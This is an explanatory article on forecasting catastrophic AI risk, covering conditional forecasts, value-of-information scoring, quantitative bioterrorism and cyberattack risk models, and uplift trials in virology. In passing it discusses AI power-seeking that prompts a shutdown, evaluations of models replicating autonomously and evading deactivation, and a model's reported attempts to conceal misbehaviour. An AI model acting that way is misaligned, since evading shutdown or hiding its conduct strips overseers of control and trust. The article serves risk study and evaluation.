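- Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be practical to make.
- AI systems kill over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat.
- Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power.

Individually, these events raised the estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. The product of these factors is more than 1,400, which would raise the group's average estimate from 0.25% to above 350%. When seven of the forecasters considered all four events happening together, the group's risk estimate rose by a factor of only 10.7.

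Overlap between the events explains only part of this difference. The separate factors are averages of individual ratios, so one extreme answer can raise them a lot, while the 10.7 compares group averages. The 10.7 also comes from a later survey, in which the average starting estimate was already 0.94%. But the later survey's method is good, because people's answers specified how the events overlapped and nobody had to guess. McCaslin and colleagues listed all 16 combinations of the four events happening or not happening, made each person's probabilities add up to 100%, and showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied.

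Ten events would need 1,024 combinations, so this only works for a short list. A forecaster with many results can group those that measure the same skill and give each group one ratio. If a new result would not much surprise someone who already knew the others in its group, whichever hypothesis is true, she should leave her estimate roughly where it is.

### The value of an answer

A forecaster who can't follow every test needs to know which ones are worth waiting for. The expected revision is no help, since it is zero for every question. Value of information measures the expected size of the change instead, so that a rise and a fall both count. Rosenberg and colleagues define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an estimate that moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is

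D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information weights the divergence after each answer by the chance of getting that answer:

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

The forecaster expects the answer to improve her score on the long-run question by this same amount, if the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

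Someone who is almost certain has little left to learn, so the raw figure is always small for people with very low estimates. The percentage-of-maximum version corrects for this. It divides the value of information by what the forecaster would gain from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. That maximum is the entropy of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty:

maximum = −*p* × log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

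Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations, each with a question that has a 20% chance of a yes. The working below uses natural logarithms. (Another base would change the divergences but not the percentages.)

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Divergence after a yes | 0.1234 | 0.0175 |
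| Divergence after a no | 0.0057 | 0.0023 |
| Value of information | 0.0292 | 0.0053 |
| Maximum | 0.5623 | 0.0560 |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned forecaster, the value of information is 0.2 × 0.1234 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.0292, which is 5.2% of the oracle's 0.5623. The percentage is this low even though a yes would cut this person's estimate by three quarters. A score of 2% or 3% is therefore rather good for a near-term question about the end of the century.

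Unlikely events also score low on this measure, even if they would greatly change a forecast. The collaboration that produced these illustrations asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. If both happened, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question scored about 0.01% of the maximum. Anyone deciding what to monitor would still want to keep that question on the list, because value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn, and a warning sign can be worth monitoring even if it will probably never appear.

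### What 22 forecasters said would change their minds

The illustrations describe the participants' best questions. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and holding video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

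They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year. This definition was much stricter than the one behind the 2026 panel's figures. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This modest convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

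It would be natural to blame the remaining gap on misunderstanding, but each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would move their estimates. One of the best was about dangerous-capability evaluations. It asked whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) "or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that state-of-the-art models can do all of the following:

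- "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication"
- "effectively acquire resources"
- "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'"

The evidence has to come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them, and the evaluators' own standards decide what counts as effective. These are the median forecasts:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 25% | 1% |
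| Risk of existential catastrophe at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Risk after a yes | 25% | 1% |
| Risk after a no | 22.78% | 0.10% |

The figures in the concerned column would break the averaging rule if they were all one person's estimates, because one answer would lower the estimate below 25% and neither would raise it above. But the figures are medians, and each can come from a different participant, so together they need not follow the rule.

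These medians give a yes a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the sceptics and 1 for the concerned group. The ratio depends on a person's existing beliefs as well as on the test. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted a demonstration. The concerned participants mostly expected such abilities eventually, and some thought a yes would be partly good news because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time. One sceptic also gave little weight to a yes, because he expected that models might barely meet the criteria and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

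Some version of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but the expected reduction was small. In the median pair, the concerned participant was at 22.9% and the sceptic at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A yes would move them to 30.5% and 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points, while a no would move them to 19.4% and 0.196%, narrowing it to about 19. The pair's combined forecast was a 22% chance of a yes. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the question is expected to close 5.35% of the gap. Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives 4.5%. Nearly all the expected agreement comes from evaluators finding nothing and the concerned participant lowering their estimate slightly.

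The most informative near-term question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about well-known researchers who work on making AI systems behave as intended. Revising an estimate because respected colleagues revised theirs can be sensible, since they may have noticed something, but it also makes it easy to count evidence twice. A forecaster counts a METR report twice if she revises after reading it and then revises again because colleagues who read the same report changed their minds.

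### How the METR question stands today

The question stays open until the end of 2030, and the 2026 results from AISI and METR don't settle it. A model's ability to take over a network of machines is relevant to acquiring resources, but it doesn't show that the model can copy itself onto those machines and keep running while people try to shut it down. Nobody was trying to shut models down in AISI's ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misbehaviour also fall far short of surviving outside a controlled environment.

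These results should still have changed the forecasts. A 1% chance of a yes looks much too low after what models did in 2026, and raising that chance should raise the risk estimate. If a sceptic now gives a yes a 30% chance and keeps the old conditional estimates of 1% and 0.1%, the overall estimate becomes 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%. It has more than tripled before any announcement from METR. If METR later announced a yes, the estimate would rise to 1%, which is less than three times 0.37%.

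Keeping the old conditional estimates, though, assumes that they still hold. They date from 2023, when few people could picture the models that a yes would involve. A sceptic who has since watched capable models arrive without catastrophe may think that a yes would be weaker evidence of catastrophe. The forecaster should ask for a fresh conditional estimate every time the standing assessment is revised.

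The participants did not say how they would respond to several answers at once. The Forecasting Research Institute names this as a problem for future work, since AI is more likely to write and release new AI by itself in a world where METR finds power-seeking. Adding the 5% from this question to the percentages from the others would therefore be the wrong way to estimate how much of the disagreement will be gone by 2030.

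### Finding better questions

In the conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for more informative questions by asking 21 experts and three superforecasters what would change their minds. Interviewees usually described a chain of increasingly worrying events, and the researchers turned these events into 75 questions with definite answers. Eight superforecasters then made the forecasts used to calculate the value of information.

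The researchers compared the questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because the popular questions were mostly about how fast AI would advance, while more of the interview questions were about harm and whether developers could control their systems. Forecasting sites also don't choose questions for their bearing on extinction, so the comparison wasn't very demanding.

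The factor of nine applies to only some of the 75 questions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each question in a first round, and the researchers collected longer forecasts on just 13, most of which they had picked because the questions scored well. With only eight forecasters, one unusual answer can also decide the ranking. The top question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of basic freedoms, scored 3.55% of the maximum on average. One forecaster gave it a 0.5% chance but said that it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which produced a score of 25% of the maximum for that forecaster. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions.

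All eight forecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so any agreement between the two studies about what sceptics find persuasive is partly due to asking the same sceptics. Both studies also record how people expect to revise their estimates, which may differ from how they actually will revise them. Most of the 2030 questions can't test this for several years, although the first real results are already available for conditional forecasts about biology.

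## Risk models that lead from a capability to a harm

It is hard to judge directly how much a test result should change the probability of a catastrophe, because many things have to happen between the capability and the harm. A risk model divides this path into steps and gives each one a probability or a quantity. For a deliberate attack, the steps usually cover how many people could try, how many want to, how often they succeed at each stage, how far the harm spreads and how much damage it does.

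Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year. They get into the network in 20% of attacks, build working malware in 25% of those cases, and achieve their goal in 40% of the cases where they have working malware. That makes 1,000 × 20% × 25% × 40% = 20 successful attacks a year. If each one costs the victim $5 million, the yearly damage is $100 million.

If a test shows that AI raises success at the malware step from 25% to 35%, the damage rises to $140 million. The forecaster should change only that step, because the test doesn't measure how many groups there are or how much a theft costs. A capability matters most at the steps where attackers usually fail. Perfect malware could at most quadruple the damage here, by raising success from 25% to 100%. If the groups already succeeded at this step 90% of the time, it would add just 11%.

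### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this approach to biology. He works at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, and he models attacks by one to five people who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He asks how the risk would change if AI passed two tests:

- In a three-month laboratory trial, AI raises the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus by 10 percentage points.
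- In an operational study, AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory.

GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives his conclusion as a rise in the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the report, those figures are the median estimates of 11 reviewers, and Righetti's own estimates are 0.15% and 1.05%.

His model has six parameters. He estimates the first four separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, for graduates and for everyone else. The table gives these estimates in that order.

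| Parameter | Estimate without AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Success in the laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | A forecasting survey, an earlier panel of 12 experts, error rates in other technical work |
| Success in practice (getting materials, avoiding detection) | 67%; 26%; 26% | Past terrorist plots, error rates on complex tasks, the survey |
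| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | Case studies, rates of other rare violence |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Expert interviews, a 2016 risk study |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | The history of natural epidemics |

The evidence gets much weaker partway through the risk model, because governments count how many people have degrees but nobody counts how many would release a virus if they could. Righetti found about two people with scientific training in 30 years who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon, or 0.01 per million per year. Recorded attempts to assassinate US presidents gave him a rate about ten times higher. Public records may miss most cases. Some experts told him that the true number of people in the US who intend to use the poison ricin is over 30 times the official count.

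The model also has to allow for attackers giving up. Righetti assumes that about half drop out each time the time required doubles. According to the survey, graduates willing to work for at least six months make up 85% of graduates' overall chance of success without AI. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months, so a short trial is the right kind of test.

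### Rebuilding the multiplication

For biology PhDs without AI, the annual probability of an epidemic is

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3/1,000,000 × 20% ≈ 0.12%

The table repeats this calculation for each group. In the middle column, the only change is that graduates' success in the laboratory, which the trial would measure, rises from 1% to 11%.

| Annual probability of an epidemic | Without AI | Trial result only | Righetti's full scenario |
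|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Graduates | 0.03% | 0.34% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 0.47% | 1.14% |

The totals are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, which come from simulations. The trial result alone roughly triples the risk and accounts for about a third of the rise in his full scenario. The rest comes from his assumptions that AI would also double the PhDs' success in the laboratory, raise everyone else's tenfold and double the intent of everyone without a PhD. These are reasonable guesses, because AI that can coach a graduate would probably help a specialist too, and more people may attempt something that has become easier. But a laboratory trial of graduates wouldn't measure any of these effects, and leaving out the change in intent alone lowers the total from 1.14% to 0.69%.

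The operational study does not directly affect the total. Righetti leaves success in practice unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out: AI would help with planning, but the people it newly enables would be less able than those who could have managed the laboratory work alone.

A test of a different skill would change the estimates for different steps. If AI could also identify new viruses with epidemic potential, Righetti would raise the chance of an epidemic after an attack from 20% to 30% and the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual probability would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

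### Changing one uncertain number

Righetti's 90% range for graduates' intent is 0.003 to 0.3 per million per year. The next table varies only this number and keeps his assumption that AI doubles it.

| Graduates' intent without AI (per million per year) | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.13% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 0.03 (Righetti's estimate) | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.44% | 7.3% | 17 |

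The risk with AI varies by a factor of 14 across this range, which no capability test can narrow. Higher intent among the PhDs, by contrast, would lower the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. If their intent were 3 per million, the top of their range, the risk would be 1.2% without AI and 3.3% with it. AI would then multiply the risk by less than three, because most of the danger would already come from people who need little help.

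Righetti's headline figures are medians from 100,000 simulations, in which each input takes a random value from its range. The mean is better for a long-run estimate, since the probability of an event in a given year is the average over its possible rates. His range with AI is 0.15% to 12.75%, so a few very high values raise the mean above the median. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the mean is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, more than double the medians.

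### What the reviewers thought

Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft with his reasoning, estimated each parameter themselves, saw the result their estimates implied, and could then give a different one. Their median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% imply a sixfold increase, close to his sevenfold estimate.

This agreement is limited support for his numbers, because the reviewers had already seen them. A larger survey, whose participants hadn't seen them, asked a broader question about human-caused epidemics and had medians of 0.3% and 1.5%. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. The median expert estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, a factor of 1.4, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000, a factor of 7. A forecaster who relied on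 these experts would therefore change the estimate much less in response to the result than one who relied on Righetti.

### From an epidemic to a catastrophe

Most of Righetti's epidemics are far too small to count in a long-run estimate of catastrophe. The 2026 panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the top of his range for an epidemic is 10 million deaths. If one in a thousand of these epidemics killed a tenth of humanity, the extra 0.9 percentage points of annual epidemic risk would add less than 0.1 points to the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100. The panel's median expert put that probability at 5%.

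The same result would greatly change estimates that use a lower threshold. If the annual rates stayed constant from 2027 to 2050, it would raise the estimated chance of at least one lone-attacker epidemic in that period from about 4% to about 22%.

### SaferAI's general method

Righetti built his model around one scenario. SaferAI, a research organisation, wants a procedure that works for many. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set it out in six steps:

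1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, success at each step and damage per successful attack.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using incident records, case studies and expert review.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark with similar tasks.
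5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI reached a given level on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplying the values and repeating many times.

In step 5, the experts make estimates assuming that a given benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers fill in the values between them. When a new AI system comes out, anyone can use its benchmark score to find the estimated risk without convening the experts again.

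Dividing a scenario into narrower steps makes each step easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a benchmark. But a detailed chain leaves out other routes to the same result, which experts might have allowed for if asked a broader question. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the product of their estimates describes an attack nobody had in mind.

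The researchers tested the review in step 3 by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and he was judging attacks without AI, for which records exist. An error in step 5 would be much harder to spot.

### The Cybench pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried expert mapping on a single step: whether a cybercrime group that has tricked its way into a large company can develop and deploy malware there. They picked five of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, which records the fastest human team's time on each. Times for the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

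The experts met online for two hours and spent about 15 minutes on each challenge. They gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it. The researchers told them to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts estimated a 30% to 35% chance with the AI systems of 2024, and a 40% to 65% chance with AI that could solve the hardest challenges. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the first range would multiply the damage by 1.2 to 1.4 and the second by 1.6 to 2.6. The lower range is out of date because the systems of 2026 are much better at hacking.

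Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining five split by group. For the fourth challenge, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The average is 48%, about seven points from the nearest individual estimate.

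The two groups interpreted the same score differently. One thought that AI able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of an ability to develop real malware, which involves many tangled problems. Discussion may have widened the split, since one expert in the first group moved from 40% to 55%. Murray and colleagues conclude that uplift studies could settle the disagreement, but that building more capture-the-flag challenges won't.

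### Measuring the step directly

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it as a standard measure for such studies. In Righetti's scenario, graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11%, a ratio of 11. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the AI needs the closest scrutiny. But a risk model needs the actual success rates, because the ratio is infinite whether AI raises the success rate from 0% to 0.1% or to 90%.

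Researchers can't ethically have volunteers make a weapon, so they use a safe substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks. Their example of a passing standard is explaining a quarter of the variation. A substitute that just met this standard would leave three quarters of the variation unexplained, even before anyone extends the result to a real attack.

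Human trials can take months, and developers may release new systems before the results are in. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with new trials as spot checks. This would replace the experts' guesses with a measured relationship. There is little usable data to fit it to yet, since by their own account existing uplift studies have small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

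### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the full SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of the nine, the best AI of the time increased the estimated damage. The estimates rose much further for AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI raised the estimates through all four factors (more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per attack), and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. If this is right, a test of how well AI carries out an attack measures only part of the risk AI adds.

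Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario. For the rest, the researchers prompted AI systems to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The results for seven of the nine scenarios therefore depend mostly on AI-generated estimates.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts closely matched the humans on probabilities but gave lower figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The humans also disagreed most about these quantities, which have no upper limit, and a hacking benchmark reveals little about them. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges too, which doesn't mean they knew more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

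Researchers have continued to look for ways around the shortage of experts in 2026. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating simulated panels rigorously, and cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes the fact that simulated experts' estimates can correlate highly with humans' as promising. But correlation is too weak a test, because if a simulated expert always gave half the human figure, the correlation would be perfect and every estimate would be wrong by a factor of two.

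*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) extends SaferAI's approach to cover biology. Cyber experts can consult decades of breach records, but biology experts have few past incidents to draw on and must judge mostly hypothetical attacks. The paper recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence on the panel, as well as specialists in biosecurity.

### Whether stated numbers are better than unstated ones

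A result can look precise even when an input is weak or inconsistent. Righetti's report gives graduates' success in practice as 50% in the text, 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary table. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD would raise the rebuilt total with AI from 1.1% to about 2%. The tables also label this row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.

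Attackers and defenders also react to AI, and a fixed link between scores and risk leaves out much of this. Criminals may switch to whichever attack AI has made easiest, while companies may use the same AI to find and fix their weaknesses. Experts who map a score to a success rate in 2025 assume the defences they know, so the mapping goes out of date as defences change, even if the benchmark stays the same.

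No set of scenarios is complete. Combining the attackers, targets and attack types on SaferAI's lists gives 560 possible scenarios for cyber alone. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, and says his figure may be closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. A forecaster who adds up the estimates from the available models and treats the sum as the total risk assumes that the omitted scenarios add no risk.

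The modellers reply that a forecaster without a model still has to judge intent, success and damage, but nobody else can see those judgements. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to disprove, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage can be compared with the losses reported each year. The inconsistency over graduates' success supports the modellers' argument, since readers can find it and work out how much it matters only because Righetti published his inputs.

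This is a good argument for writing the judgements down, but it doesn't show that multiplying six guesses is more accurate than making a single overall guess. SaferAI's warning about dividing scenarios too finely suggests that it may not be. Righetti's reviewers could give a final figure that differed from the model's, and several did. A forecaster can do the same and then look for the step that explains the difference.

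How soon outcomes can show that a risk model is wrong depends on how often the harm occurs. Cybercrime is common enough for a tenfold error to show up within a few years. Righetti's epidemics are so rare that the probability of ten years without one is 98.5% at his lower rate and 90% at his higher one. Ten such years would favor the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so they would hardly test the model. Researchers can test some of its inputs much sooner, for example by running laboratory trials with novices or checking how often DNA suppliers catch suspicious orders.

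## Forecasts made before the result: the biology case

A forecaster who judges a test result only after seeing it can choose a likelihood ratio that protects their existing view. They can decide that the test was too easy if they think AI is fairly harmless, or that it measured the last missing skill if they are already alarmed. A conditional forecast, a probability stated on the assumption that a named event occurs, makes this harder. Before the result is known, the forecaster writes down a new estimate for each possible result. If they later want to revise by a different amount, they have to say what they have learned in the meantime.

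Forecasters have made conditional forecasts of this kind about biology, and some of the real results have since come in.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a particular capability. The institute told them to assume that the result came in the first quarter of 2026.

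One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the test. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The scenario set a higher bar, requiring AI to match the best of five teams of virologists.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
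|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies a likelihood ratio of about 5, which is large for one written test.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected the virology result after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

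### Whether 1.5% became the right estimate

The case for moving to 1.5% starts with the experts' own figures. Suppose an expert gave the virology result a 10% chance of happening by early 2026. For the overall estimate to be 0.3%, the estimate without the result must have been about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% = 0.3%. So the 0.3% was mostly an estimate of the risk if AI did not pass the test, and AI has since passed it. An expert who stays at 0.3% has to explain why the 1.5% was wrong.

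Experts who expected the result in the 2030s probably pictured a model that could also do many other things, such as plan months of laboratory work. The model that passed in 2025 may have lacked those abilities. If so, the test was easier than the experts had thought, and passing it is weaker evidence of danger than they assumed.

The conditional estimates also look imprecise. The median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a written test than if AI actually enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, although the second condition is much closer to an attack. These are medians, so it's possible that no individual expert held both views. The 1.5% is therefore better evidence that the experts thought the risk would rise several-fold than that it would rise exactly fivefold. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, drew a similarly cautious conclusion in a TIME article reposted by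 Wish Pittsburgh, saying that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey. Some months after o3's result, the institute asked 77 people about the risk in 2028. The definition was broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. So 1.5% had not become the usual estimate among people asked to think about the question. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a commitment, because the survey covered a different group of people from the earlier forecasts, and some of them may not have known about o3's score.

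An expert who gave 1.5% in advance should have treated that figure as the default once o3 passed, and lowered it only for reasons that would have persuaded them before they saw the score. A feeling that 1.5% is too high isn't enough, but the expert could cite doubts about whether a written test reflects laboratory work, because people had raised those doubts for years.

### Forecasts with safeguards

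The institute also asked how far two protective measures would lower the risk. One would require frontier AI models to be proprietary, so nobody outside the developer could download them, and to have protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The other would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the two measures together would cut the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase.

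A forecaster can't claim this reduction yet. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a report in Science on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, but the forecast assumed rules in all the major economies. The condition on AI models is even further from being met. If downloadable models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, models at o3's general level were available to download by about April 2026. The experts also gave the 0.4% figure for the influenza scenario, so it isn't a direct estimate of the risk after a model passes the virology test.

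### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether written scores carry over to laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports the 153-person trial that found no significant effect of AI. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

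The researchers gave everyone the goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests. The models included o3, which had matched the virologists.

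The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that this comparison could easily miss a real benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if language models make no difference as it is if they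 double the odds. For a tripling, the ratio is about 3.5.

The researchers therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they added after seeing how few people finished. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further on average, and a higher proportion of them completed the step in question at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Their clearest advantage was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without language models, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance.

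### What the trial rules out

The trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. A simple 95% interval, calculated from the raw counts, for the difference in the core tasks runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. Righetti based his bioterrorism estimate on a 10-point rise in a somewhat different trial. Anyone who believed in early 2025 that AI had already met a condition like his should have become much less confident.

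The result is much weaker evidence about experienced biologists, who were not in the trial, and about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports SecureBio and RAND's review of the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. In the language-model group, 60 people had ordered materials, and the trial had recorded 56 of them as choosing the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

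The notebooks show that many of the 56 had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. The other 29 people ran an experiment that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

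Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason not to apply the null result to current models. But it is still a prediction that a new trial would find a different result, and the people who picked the right DNA may also have been better at laboratory work.

### How forecasters predicted the trial and responded to it

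*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes checking estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. The trial allowed such a check because the institute had asked its 77 forecasters to predict the result beforehand.

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
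| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate, though the differences between such small groups are noisy. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all, but their medians imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI, a factor of 1.3 compared with 2 for the superforecasters.

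Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

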